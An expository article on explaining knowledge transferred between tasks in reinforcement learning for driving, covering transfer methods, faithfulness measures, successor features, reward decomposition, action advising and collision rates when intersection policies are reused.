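# Interpreting Transferred Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning for High-Stakes Decisions Such as Automated Driving

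## Policies, transfer and explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Where an error can kill someone, engineers usually let the agent do most of its learning somewhere safer, such as a simulator, and then reuse what it learned, which is called transfer learning. Interpretability researchers look for ways to show people why a trained system acts as it does. Both subjects matter when someone has to decide whether a car that learned to drive in one place may drive in another, and wants to know what knowledge it has carried over.

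### One decision at a crossing

Picture a car approaching a painted pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h while someone stands at the kerb. The *state* is everything in the situation that bears on what happens next: the car's speed and position, the crossing, the person. The *actions* open to the car are, to keep things simple, braking and keeping going. The designers choose the *reward*, say 1 for each time step of progress, 0 for a step spent stopping, and −100 for a collision. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The *return* is the total reward over an episode (one run from start to finish), with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

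return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Add the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, and these parts form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such a problem. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey they revised in 2023, define two quantities on top of it. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards:

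Q(s,a) = expected value of [reward now + γ · V(next state)]

The crossing example can be worked through with invented numbers. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the road beyond is worth a return of 5, a collision is worth −100, and a person at the kerb steps in front of a moving car 5 times in 100. Braking earns nothing now but leads safely to the road beyond, so Q(s, brake) = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Keeping going earns 1 now but carries a 5% chance of a collision, so Q(s, keep going) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100) = 0.775. The car should brake. If people step out only once in 100 times, the second figure rises to 4.555 and keeping going is narrowly better. The car, the road and the reward are the same in both cases, so the better action depends on how pedestrians behave in the place where the agent learned.

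### Source and target

The *source* is the task or environment in which the agent acquired its knowledge, and the *target* is the one in which that knowledge is reused. Zhu and colleagues define transfer learning as seeking the best policy for the target by combining outside information from one or more sources with information from the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning is then the special case with no outside information. The transferred knowledge may be network weights, value estimates, recorded demonstrations, a teacher's advice or an extra reward signal.

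Source and target can differ in any part of the decision process. A new town may contain roundabouts the agent has never seen (states), a heavier vehicle may steer through a smaller range (actions), a new operator may penalise harsh braking (reward), and bolder pedestrians or wet roads change how likely each outcome of an action is (transition probabilities). Differences in transition probabilities are harder to detect because a camera may not show them, as with the two versions of the crossing above, which would look identical in a photograph.

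Access to the target also varies. In *zero-shot* transfer, the policy is used in the target without any training there, while in *few-shot* transfer it first gets a small number of interactions. *Transfer Learning for Customized Car Racing Environments* (2026) notes that querying the target can require substantial resources, and on public roads it is also dangerous. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls transfer positive when the target agent does better than it would by learning from scratch, and negative when the transferred knowledge delays or hinders learning. Negative transfer can happen when the knowledge is out of date or the source and target decision processes are incompatible.

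Researchers have run many of the driving studies in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving released in 2017. CARLA renders streets, traffic, pedestrians and weather, sends simulated camera images and other sensor readings to the policy, and carries out the policy's steering, throttle and brake commands. The policy's actions therefore change what it observes next, which makes this a closed-loop test. The simulator contains several towns, so a researcher can train a policy in one and test it in another without endangering anybody, although this only tests transfer between simulated towns.

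### Where the question comes from

In *Towards Interpretable Explanations for Transfer Learning in Sequential Tasks*, a four-page position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ramakrishnan and Shah (2016) called for an agent that explains how it learns a new task from prior knowledge. Programs that explained decisions in a Markov decision process already existed. One of them filled in sentence templates with the number of times the agent could expect to reach a given state. But many such programs assumed an agent with no prior experience. Ramakrishnan and Shah's agent would find the earlier task most similar to the new one, adapt the old solution, explain the adaptation to a person, and learn from that person's corrections. They named elder care, education and health care as applications but did not mention driving, and they reported no experiment. They defined an interpretable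 explanation as communication of the agent's reasoning that improves human understanding of how it learns. This definition depends on the explanation's effect on the listener and does not separately require the explanation to be true of the agent.

Zhu and colleagues wrote in a closing section of their survey, on future research, that interpretability could help avoid catastrophic decisions in tasks such as driving and health care. They added that interpretable transfer in reinforcement learning had no clear definition and no framework for evaluating it. They cited the position paper and one method for learning from visual demonstrations as existing efforts. The claim about catastrophic decisions is a single sentence with no experiment behind it, so it is better read as a hope than a finding.

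The surveys of 2025 and 2026 do not seem to have closed the gap. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed taxonomy even for the field as a whole. It sorts methods by what they explain, with 176 works addressing the policy, 90 a single action, and only 13 a sequence of interactions. Of the 238 papers that fall squarely within the field, 55 compare their method with another explanation method, and 55 include a user study. The survey does not include transferred knowledge among the things to be explained or in its closing list of needs, which covers comparisons, metrics, user studies and better interfaces.

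Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead divide the field into four levels. Feature-level methods identify the parts of an observation that influence an action, state-level methods identify the critical moments in an episode, and dataset-level methods identify the training examples that shaped the policy. Model-level methods make the policy itself understandable. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) uses the same four levels. The dataset level comes closest to transfer because it concerns the origins of behaviour, but it does not separate experience in a source from experience in a target.

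Baier, Keane and colleagues propose a third scheme in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview. They list three things one might explain: the sequence of decisions and whatever influenced it, the algorithm, and the environment. The influences include the agent's history, so the scheme could cover transfer, but the overview still describes a unified taxonomy as a next step. The overview grew out of a September 2024 seminar, which Baier, Keane and colleagues documented in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*. The seminar's reinforcement-learning group observed that an explanation can be local or global both in how many states it covers and in how long a stretch of time it covers. The group also mentioned a counterfactual about how the agent's choice would change if the task changed. This is close to what an explanation of transfer would need, but it was only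 one example in a draft.

Existing work addresses parts of this problem separately. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) surveys metrics that estimate whether knowledge from a source will help in a target, but these metrics don't explain individual decisions. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) took a model trained on one of two Atari games, Krull and Hero, ran it on the other, and found that its attention mask (the parts of the screen the network weights most heavily) partly carried over. This is direct evidence of what transferred, but it comes from a single pair of video games.

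### Origin, reliance and validity

"Interpretable transfer" has no agreed definition, so it helps to split it into three questions: what knowledge came from the source (*origin*), whether the policy uses that knowledge when it acts in the target (*reliance*), and whether the knowledge is still correct there (*validity*).

Suppose a policy learned to drive in a town where everyone crosses the road on painted stripes. It brakes when stripes appear, which works in that town. Its owners then move it to a second town, where people cross wherever they like. An engineer computes a saliency map, a picture of how strongly each part of the image affects the policy's output, and the map highlights the stripes. To check this, she removes the stripes from the image and leaves the pedestrian in. The policy no longer brakes, which is good evidence that it relies on the stripes, at least in that scene.

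The map and the edited image do not show her whether braking for stripes is a sound rule in the second town, since they would have come out the same in the first, where it was. She also needs to know how often people in the second town step out where there are no stripes, and what the car does in closed-loop tests when they do. Inspecting the network cannot tell her either. Nor does she know where the habit came from. The policy may have learned it in the first town, or during retraining in the second, on some street where people do keep to the crossing. A copy of the policy from before retraining would help to settle that, as would a policy trained only in the second town.

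Conversely, a network may carry over a feature from the source that no longer affects any action. The feature has then transferred, but the policy does not rely on it.

Causal reinforcement learning, which models the mechanisms that produce states and rewards, treats validity formally. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a selection variable that marks the mechanisms that differ between source and target. Unmarked mechanisms carry over directly. For the marked ones, an engineer takes new measurements in the target and combines them with the stable parts learned in the source. At the crossing, the braking distance on dry asphalt might carry over, but someone would have to count again how often people step out. In the calculation above, changing that rate from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 reverses which action is better. The approach requires knowing which mechanisms differ, and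 a saliency map does not show this.

This limits how much interpretability can help avert catastrophes. An explanation that establishes what a policy relies on can prevent an accident only if the reader knows the target well enough to see that stripes are the wrong thing to rely on.

### Readable policies, added explanations and faithfulness

A person can follow some policies, such as a small decision tree, a list of rules or a short equation, from observation to action. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a policy in an inherently understandable form. *Post-hoc* explanations, such as saliency maps and surrogate models, come after training and leave the original policy unchanged. A surrogate model is a readable model trained to imitate an opaque network. Saulières counts 34 works that use one, and in 17 of them it is a decision tree.

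If a readable policy contains the rule "stripes within 20 metres: brake", anyone can see that it relies on the stripes, but being readable doesn't make the rule any more valid in the new town. Post-hoc explanations may also be wrong about the policy itself. For example, a surrogate can brake for the pedestrian while the network it imitates brakes for the stripes, and the two will agree on every scene that contains both a pedestrian and stripes.

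Such a surrogate lacks *faithfulness*, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Cheng and colleagues report that reinforcement learning researchers commonly test faithfulness by removing the features, states or data that the explanation marks as critical and checking that the agent's performance drops substantially. They then remove the parts marked as unimportant and check that performance hardly changes.

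That sounds straightforward, but accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Write s(x) for the model's score for the output under explanation, here the probability of braking. Two of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues examine are:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the selected features)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except the selected features)

A low sufficiency score is good, because the selected features nearly reproduce the decision by themselves. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because the decision weakens without them. Take a made-up scene with stripes, a pedestrian and the brake lights of the car ahead, in which the policy brakes with probability 0.9. With parts of the scene removed, the probabilities are:

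| What remains in the scene | Probability of braking |
|---|---|
| Stripes only | 0.60 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.30 |
| Stripes and brake lights | 0.65 |
| Pedestrian and brake lights | 0.85 |

The explanation "it braked for the stripes" has a sufficiency score of 0.30, against 0.60 for "it braked for the pedestrian". Lower sufficiency scores are better, so this measure favours the stripes. Higher comprehensiveness scores are better, and that measure favours the pedestrian, with 0.25 against 0.05 for the stripes. An engineer worried about this policy would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these two respectable measures they used.

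Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three measures. The third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that assign a weight to each feature. It is the average squared error when those weights are used to predict how the score changes with the input. They trace the disagreement to choices that the idea of faithfulness leaves open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They propose justifying those choices from the setting, and try this on the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. For a transferred driving policy, the same reasoning suggests choosing altered inputs that resemble those in the target town, rather than, for example, blanking out a rectangle in a street image, which makes it unlike either town.

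*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations of a policy that plays Crafter, an open-world survival game. A language model reads an explanation and then predicts what the policy will do in an unseen state. An explanation counts as more faithful when more of these predictions are correct. If the test states came from the target environment, this kind of score would at least show whether an explanation written in the source environment still describes the policy after transfer.

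Baier and colleagues point out that even a faithful list of features can identify what influenced one action without showing how that action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. For example, a saliency map can show an engineer that crosswalk stripes made the car brake, but not whether the policy learned to anticipate a person there or simply to stop at white paint.

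## What each method of transfer passes on, and how much of it can be read

A saliency map helps explain a policy after it has been trained. An engineer can also examine the knowledge being transferred from source to target, and how much she learns depends on its form. Network weights are hard to interpret because they are millions of unlabelled numbers, but anyone can check a recommended action such as "brake here". Other forms of transferred knowledge are easier to read than weights but harder than recommended actions.

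### Copied weights

The simplest form of transfer is fine-tuning, in which engineers copy the source network's weights into the target network and continue training. They may freeze some layers so that the new training cannot change them. Driving systems built on language models inherit weights in the same way.

An inspector can see which layers the engineers copied and how much each weight has changed since, but she can't tell from this whether a layer holds a rule such as "brake for stripes". *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning* (Campbell, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice as trial and error, in which people copy different sets of layers until the target policy performs well enough, with little insight into what they transferred.

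In their own experiments, the results depended heavily on the choice of layers. In the source task, an agent crossed a small grid of four connected rooms to reach a goal. In the target task, a locked door stood in the way, so the agent had to fetch a key first. After 500,000 steps, an agent that learned the target task from scratch had an average return of 0.53. Copying all the layers and fine-tuning them gave 0.06, an almost complete failure. Copying only the input layers gave 0.56, or 0.46 if the researchers froze them. The researchers found out which choices helped by running each version.

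Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, make the source's contribution easier to isolate. Engineers freeze the source network and build a second network beside it for the target task, with side connections that feed the old network's layers into the new one's. Source knowledge can enter only through these connections, so an engineer can do as Rusu and colleagues did, adding noise to one layer at a time and measuring how much the target policy's performance drops. This gives good evidence of where the knowledge came from and how much the policy relies on it. However, an engineer who finds that the policy needs the old network's second layer still doesn't know what that layer represents. The combined network also grows with every new task, which Campbell and colleagues give as one reason plain fine-tuning remains more common.

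### A teacher's outputs

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs, such as the probability of each action or the path the teacher would drive. The student can be a readable decision tree. More often it is another neural network, and then an inspector can read the teacher's outputs but not either network.

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's electric-car division, shows what can be lost when a teacher model trains a student model to drive. The teacher receives the recorded positions of up to 96 other road users, a local map and the state of the traffic lights, but no camera images. It learned by trial and error in simulated traffic built from 922,703 recorded scenes. The student receives only camera images. For each recorded frame, the engineers ran the teacher forward for 20 steps and trained the student to propose a path close to the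 teacher's. The student did not use a simulator during this training.

An engineer could plot those paths on a map and check, say, how much room the teacher leaves when it passes a cyclist. The paths do not include the teacher's value estimates, which come from its critic, a network that estimates future return with a separate output for each term of the reward. The student does not receive this critic. It learns to score its own candidate paths on six criteria, including collision avoidance, progress and comfort, from training targets computed with a benchmark's formula. The scores can show why the student preferred one path to another, but not why the teacher drove the way it did.

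The student also drives differently from the teacher. In the company's own tests on a benchmark built from recorded drives, the student scored higher than the teacher for progress (93.1 against 91.5) but lower for time to collision (96.0 against 99.1), where a higher score is safer. Training on extra simulated scenes raised the student's time-to-collision score to 97.3, still below the teacher's. Anyone relying on an explanation of the teacher would therefore overestimate the safety margin of the policy that goes into the car.

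Distillation has no built-in way to filter out unhelpful knowledge either. In the locked-door task, Campbell and colleagues penalized the student for departing from the teacher's action probabilities and reduced the penalty over time. The student reached 0.92, compared with 0.53 when learning from scratch. The method did substantially worse when they made the source and target routes less alike, which they attributed to its passing on everything the teacher had learned, whether or not it was helpful.

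### Recorded demonstrations

A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions recorded from a human driver or another policy. Zhu and colleagues distinguish imitation learning, in which the agent only copies the expert, from learning from demonstrations, in which the agent also collects rewards in the target and can improve on an expert who made mistakes.

Recordings are easy to inspect because an engineer can replay them and check for missing situations, such as wet roads or pedestrians who cross away from painted stripes. *DriveZero* describes a related problem with human driving logs, which show only one future for each scene, even where several actions would have been acceptable, and rarely include recoveries from dangerous positions. But a recording doesn't show which part of the scene the driver was responding to. If everyone in the first town crosses on painted stripes, the recordings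 fit both a driver who brakes for people and one who brakes for stripes.

InfoGAIL (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) was an early attempt to extract something readable from demonstrations. Human drivers have different styles, and a policy that imitates all of them at once can end up with an average style that no human would use. InfoGAIL therefore gives the policy an extra input, called a code, and trains it so that a second network can infer the code from the resulting driving. This encourages different codes to produce visibly different behaviour. The recordings had no style labels, yet in a racing simulator one code came to produce overtaking on the left and another on the right. In a separate test, different codes corresponded to taking the inside and the outside of a bend.

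The researchers could then choose a style by setting the code, an advantage over an unlabelled network, but they still had to watch the car to find out what each code meant. Everything else the policy had learned from the recordings, such as its following distance or when to brake, remained in the weights.

### Extra rewards

Source knowledge can also reach the target as additional reward. A common method starts from a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising state s looked in the source, and adds the following to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

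F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a small bonus for moving to a more promising state and a small penalty for moving to a worse one. Over an episode, each intermediate state's discounted potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions cannot change that amount, so the best policy stays the same and only the learning process differs.

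If Φ is a short formula, such as the negative of the distance to the destination, a person can read all the transferred knowledge. More often, Φ is the teacher's value network, which a person can only query one state at a time.

Campbell and colleagues tested a version of this with the teacher's value estimates. In the locked-door task, where the agent earned reward only at the goal, shaping gave 0.65, compared with 0.53 for learning from scratch. In a second version, which also penalised the agent for leaving the best route, shaping gave −0.68, compared with 0.63 from scratch. The teacher had never encountered a door, so it probably overvalued squares on the far side of one. They suggest that the student never became independent of the teacher because the shaping did not fade. This does not contradict the cancellation argument, which concerns which policy is best, not how soon an agent finds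 it.

### Successor features

Successor features carry knowledge as predictions with names. They come from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, who considered tasks that share an environment but have different rewards. Suppose designers describe each step of driving by three features: progress, closeness to others and harshness (hard braking or steering). Write these as a vector φ, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them, r = φ·w. The action value from the previous section then becomes:

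Q(s,a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

= E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w

= ψ(s,a)·w

The weights w are the same at every step, so they come outside the expectation. The remaining factor, ψ(s,a), is the vector of successor features. It gives the discounted amounts of progress, closeness and harshness to expect if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy. This vector depends on the road, the traffic and the policy, while w contains only the designers' priorities. If the designers change w, they can recompute every action value by multiplying ψ by the new weights, without any more driving.

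Take a car that is about to merge onto a motorway. With invented numbers, merging has ψ = (8, 3, 1) and waiting has ψ = (5, 0.5, 0.5). The weights are w = (1, −0.5, −0.2), so progress is good and the other two are bad. Multiplying each feature by its weight gives:

| Action | Progress | Closeness | Harshness | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | +8 | −1.5 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Wait | +5 | −0.25 | −0.1 | 4.65 |

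The table is both the calculation behind the decision and an explanation of it. The car merges because merging scores 3 more than waiting on progress and only 1.35 less on closeness and harshness combined. If a more cautious operator sets the weight on closeness to −2, the score for merging falls to 1.8 and the score for waiting to 3.9, so the car waits. An engineer can see which weight changed the decision, and the predictions did not have to change.

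Those predictions still assume that once the car has merged or waited, it will drive as it did before. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that successor features depend on the current policy and on the environment's transition probabilities.

Rain changes the transition probabilities. Suppose cars take longer to slow down on a wet road, so the true closeness for merging rises from 3 to 7. Under the original weights, merging is now worth 8 − 3.5 − 0.2 = 4.3, less than the 4.65 for waiting. A car that still uses the old ψ will compute 6.3 and merge. It will also print the same table as before, with −1.5 under closeness. The table is a faithful explanation because its numbers determined the action, but the −1.5 is now wrong. Someone would have to measure closeness again in the rain to detect the error.

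This breaks Barreto and colleagues' condition that the environment's dynamics must stay the same while the reward changes. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) relaxes that condition by treating the source's successor features as noisy measurements of the target's. It uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. In the merging example, this could replace the single value 3 with a range, which would help only if it were wide enough to include 7.

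An agent may have several stored policies, each from a different earlier task. It can evaluate all of them under the new weights and take the action with the highest value any of them offers. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. It gives an inspector a direct answer about origin, because she can look up which stored policy supplied the winning value. It also comes with a guarantee. If no stored value is wrong by more than ε, the combined policy π satisfies:

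Q^π(s,a) ≥ (the best value among the stored policies) − 2ε/(1−γ)

With exact values, the combined policy is at least as good as every policy in the library. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 100ε at γ = 0.98. An error of 0.1 therefore allows a loss of 10, more than either action is worth on the dry road. The wet road makes one stored value wrong by 2, which allows a loss of 200. The theorem still holds, but the bound is too loose to help decide whether to merge.

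A second theorem bounds how far the combined policy can fall short of the best possible policy for the new task. The bound grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights in the library, which quantifies the intuition that familiar tasks are safer. But the distance reflects only what the designers want, so a task that differs from an old one only because it is raining has the same weights and counts as identical.

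The method transferred well when its condition held. Barreto and colleagues had an agent collect good objects and avoid bad ones in a four-room map, and changed the objects' rewards 250 times. Successor features more than doubled the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies. In one version the agent received features that matched the reward exactly, and in others it learned its own from the first 20 tasks. The versions with learned features seemed to reach good performance faster. But learned features have no names, so with them the table above would have no column headings.

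The reward must also be a weighted sum of features, which *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) identifies as a practical limitation. Barreto and colleagues reply that any reward can take this form, since the reward itself can serve as a feature. That is correct, and enough for computing Q, but an explanation based on that single feature would not break the reward into parts.

### Explaining agents by reward component

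Splitting values by reward component, as the columns of the merging table do, has a longer history as *reward decomposition*. An agent can learn a separate action value for each part of the reward, instead of learning ψ, and take their weighted sum. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) writes this as Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + …, which is the same sum with Qᵢ in place of the components of ψ.

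The idea suits driving because designers usually build the reward from several parts. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) rewards progress and penalises closeness to others, harsh movement and straying from the path, much as in the merging example. But its critics output a single number, which doesn't show how much of an action's value comes from safety.

Separate values would also make some design errors easier to find. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) warns that if progress has the lowest weight, the agent may learn never to move. In the merging example, a progress weight of 0.1 gives waiting a value of 0.15 and merging −0.9, and the table would show that progress now has little influence. More columns are not always better, however. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that merging needs stronger rewards for safety and interaction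 than simple lane keeping does, but that too many reward terms can conflict and obscure the main goal.

Two experiments tested whether people understand agents better when they see the reward components as bars. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports the earlier one, in which 124 people without AI training watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Each person saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither, and afterwards described how the agent made its decisions. Those who saw reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who did not. The advantage for saliency maps was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

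The agent in this game had a flaw relevant to transfer. Its reward bars showed large expected penalties for damaging friendly forces, even for actions that attacked enemies. During training, the agent had sometimes acted at random to explore and had hit its own side. The random actions stopped when training ended, but its value estimates still included those accidents. The bars accurately showed the agent's estimates, but the estimates were out of date, much like the closeness figure on the wet road. Only 8 of the 124 people noticed the error. All 8 were in the groups that saw the bars, which made the error visible, but most people in those groups missed it.

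Showing people both kinds of explanation also had drawbacks. At three of the 14 decision points, the group that saw both predicted the agent's next move worst, and the group with no explanation predicted it best. The group that saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

In the later experiment, reported in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained four agents to drive on a simulated motorway, with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping right. They asked 127 people to work out what each agent preferred. Reward bars improved the answers significantly, both here and in a Pacman game with 159 people, but people still made many mistakes. One driving agent, "Fast and Furious", received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for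 changing lanes. For preferences this close, only about 55% of people's comparisons were right when they saw reward bars for the agent's most consequential moments, and 26% when they saw videos of the same moments without bars. In the motorway experiment, the bars did not make people more confident or satisfied.

These agents also lost 3 points for a crash, but the display had bars only for the three positive rewards. A viewer could have learned that an agent preferred speed to the right-hand lane without learning how much weight it gave to crashing. The three bars were enough for Septon and colleagues to measure whether people could identify preferences, but a safety engineer would also want a bar for the crash penalty.

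*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) goes further by treating safety as a constraint that the policy must satisfy, rather than as a term in the weighted sum. The method transfers both the constraint and the task's goals to new tasks. In the merging example, closeness would have its own limit, and no amount of progress could make up for exceeding it. The limit would still depend on an up-to-date estimate of closeness.

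### Advised actions

The most readable channel is plain advice. A teacher trained in the source watches a student learn in the target and sometimes chooses its action. Campbell and colleagues call their version Introspective Action Advising, because the teacher checks whether its own experience still applies before it advises. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a teacher in the source and keep its policy together with its value function, V_source.
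2. They make a copy of the value function, V_new, and go on training it with the rewards the student collects in the target.
3. For an initial period the teacher only observes. After that, it considers giving advice with a probability that shrinks at every step.
4. When it does consider advising, it compares the two estimates for the current state s. If |V_new(s) − V_source(s)| ≤ ε, the student must take the teacher's action. Otherwise the student takes its own.
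5. Both the student and V_new learn from what happened, with a correction for the fact that two different policies chose the actions.

The student gradually takes control as the probability in step 3 shrinks, halving about every 69,000 steps in the locked-door task. This shift matters because the teacher's action may still lead to a familiar outcome long after the student could have found a better one.

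Unlike the stored ψ, the teacher's estimate can adapt to rain. If merging was worth 6.3 in the source and V_new has fallen to 4.3 on the wet road, the gap is 2, and any ε below 2 blocks the advice. But V_new can fall only after the student has driven on the wet road and got worse results, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road.

In the locked-door task, the method reached an average return of 0.95, the best of the methods tested, against 0.53 for learning from scratch. The paper's text gives the improvement as 66%, although these figures imply 79%. When the teacher advised at every step and its advice never faded out, the student learned no useful policy. Campbell and colleagues then took a teacher trained on one Atari game, Air Raid, and used it to advise students on ten others, with four training runs for each game. The table gives the change in return after 10 million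 steps, compared with learning from scratch.

| Method | Games improved, of 10 | Worst | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspective advice | 9 | −10% | 4.6% | 99% |
| Advice that only fades with time | 7 | −48% | 5.4% | 93% |
| Distillation by penalty | 8 | −21% | 3.6% | 43% |
| Distillation by shaped reward | 3 | −93% | −3.9% | 72% |
| All layers copied, then fine-tuned | 3 | −90% | −3.0% | 73% |
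| Input layers copied, then fine-tuned | 5 | −33% | 0.7% | 31% |
| Input layers copied and frozen | 0 | −95% | −66% | −7% |

The method's main strength here is that it seldom does much harm. Its typical gain is small, slightly below that of advice that simply fades with time. The "nine of ten" figure is generous because it includes Pitfall, where the average return was −4 both with and without advice. The researchers also tried three values of the threshold ε for each game and reported the best, an advantage the other methods did not have. The choice of ε mattered in some games. In Centipede, the highest threshold caused performance to drop sharply as soon as the advice began.

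Campbell and colleagues claim that the transferred knowledge is interpretable because an observer can examine each state in which the teacher gave advice, along with the action it advised. In their example from the locked-door task, the teacher has never seen a key and recommends walking towards the locked door, and the method rejects this advice three times. Once the student has the key and has passed the door, the teacher's advice is useful again and the student follows it. This sequence is much easier to understand than a table of weights.

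However, the illustration uses a stricter filter (ε = 0.1) than the main results, which use the task's default of 0.9. The best average return in the task was 0.95, so a gap of 0.9 covers nearly the whole range and the filter lets almost everything through. The researchers' map of where the teacher advised shows that at 0.9 it often advised in the part of the grid where its advice may be unhelpful.

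The filter also lets all advice through at first, because V_new begins as a copy of V_source and the gap is zero in every state until V_new starts to learn. The initial observation period exists partly to prevent this, but its length was zero in the locked-door task. In a rare situation that the student has hardly met, such as a child running out between parked cars, V_new may have changed little from V_source. A small gap can then mean either that the situation is the same in both places or that there is no evidence yet, and the log of advice looks the same in both cases.

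Like a recorded drive, the log does not contain the teacher's reasons, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the teacher was braking for people or for stripes. The log also does not show what the student retained. By the end of training the advice has almost stopped, and whatever the student learned from it is in the student's weights, along with everything the student learned on its own. Campbell and colleagues did not test whether reading the advice helped people predict the student's behaviour.

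A policy can also have similar value in the source and the target but different risk, which matters for high-stakes decisions. Suppose the teacher's policy earned a return of 14 every time in the source. In the target it earns 20 in 95 runs out of 100 and crashes in the other 5, for a return of −100 each. The average is still 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14, so the gap in value is zero and the advice passes at any threshold despite the crashes. *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (2021) proves a related result. When the aim is to avoid highly variable returns, generalised policy improvement can lose its guarantee if it evaluates the stored policies by their average returns. The paper addresses this by including risk in the evaluation.

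Campbell and colleagues' Atari experiments also reduced every reward to its sign, so that all gains counted as +1 and all losses as −1. This is a common way to put games with different scoring systems on the same scale, but it would be dangerous in a car. A collision would count the same as a moment of harsh braking, and the teacher's comparison could not distinguish a target with more collisions from one with more harsh braking.

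## How transferred knowledge leads to unsafe decisions

Transferred knowledge can cause crashes in several ways. Even when a teacher's advice is filtered, the filter can pass a policy that earns the same average return in the target task as another but crashes more often. Most of the evidence comes from simulators and video games, and the clearest driving measurements concern the small decision of when a stopped car should enter an intersection.

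### Negative transfer at intersections

Isele, Cosgun and Fujimura (2017), in *Analyzing Knowledge Transfer in Deep Q-Networks for Autonomously Handling Multiple Intersections*, used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Every 0.2 seconds, a network estimated the values of going and waiting and chose between them. The reward was +1 for getting across, −1 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. The researchers trained one network on each of five tasks for 25,000 iterations, then tested it unchanged on the other four. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision.

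| Task tested | Right-turn network | Left-turn network | Two-lane-left network | Straight-on network | Six-lane network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 0.96 | 1.50 | 18.8 | 1.80 | 25.8 |
| Left turn | 12.3 | 3.65 | 23.1 | 4.84 | 33.7 |
| Left turn across two lanes | 29.8 | 23.6 | 8.15 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| Straight on | 12.7 | 2.74 | 21.0 | 2.34 | 30.0 |
| Crossing six lanes | 41.2 | 39.2 | 27.6 | 37.4 | 21.4 |

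No network copied from another task did better than the one trained for the task itself. On the left turn across two lanes, the car crashed in 29.8% of trials with the network trained on right turns, compared with 8.15% with the network trained on that left turn. Isele and colleagues suspect that right-turn training harms multi-lane driving because a car turning right can ignore a lane of traffic that matters in every other task.

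The name of a manoeuvre does not reliably predict what will transfer. The ordinary left-turn network was almost as safe as the specialist at going straight on, but it crashed nearly three times as often as the specialist when the left turn crossed two lanes. Transfer also worked better from left turns to right turns than the reverse. The left-turn network crashed in 1.5% of right turns, while the right-turn network crashed in 12.3% of left turns.

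The six-lane network was trained on the hardest task, but it still crashed in a quarter of right turns, the easiest task. In the turns it completed, it took 4.02 seconds on average, compared with 4.70 for the right-turn network, so an engineer who looked only at travel times would have preferred the six-lane network.

These are cases of negative transfer, at least for a policy that gets no further training on the target task. The results changed when the researchers added that training. They trained a network on one task for 10,000 iterations, deliberately stopping early to leave room for improvement, and then fine-tuned it on another for 25,000. In every pair of tasks they tested, this network performed better at the start of fine-tuning than a network with random weights, and in several pairs it also performed better at the end.

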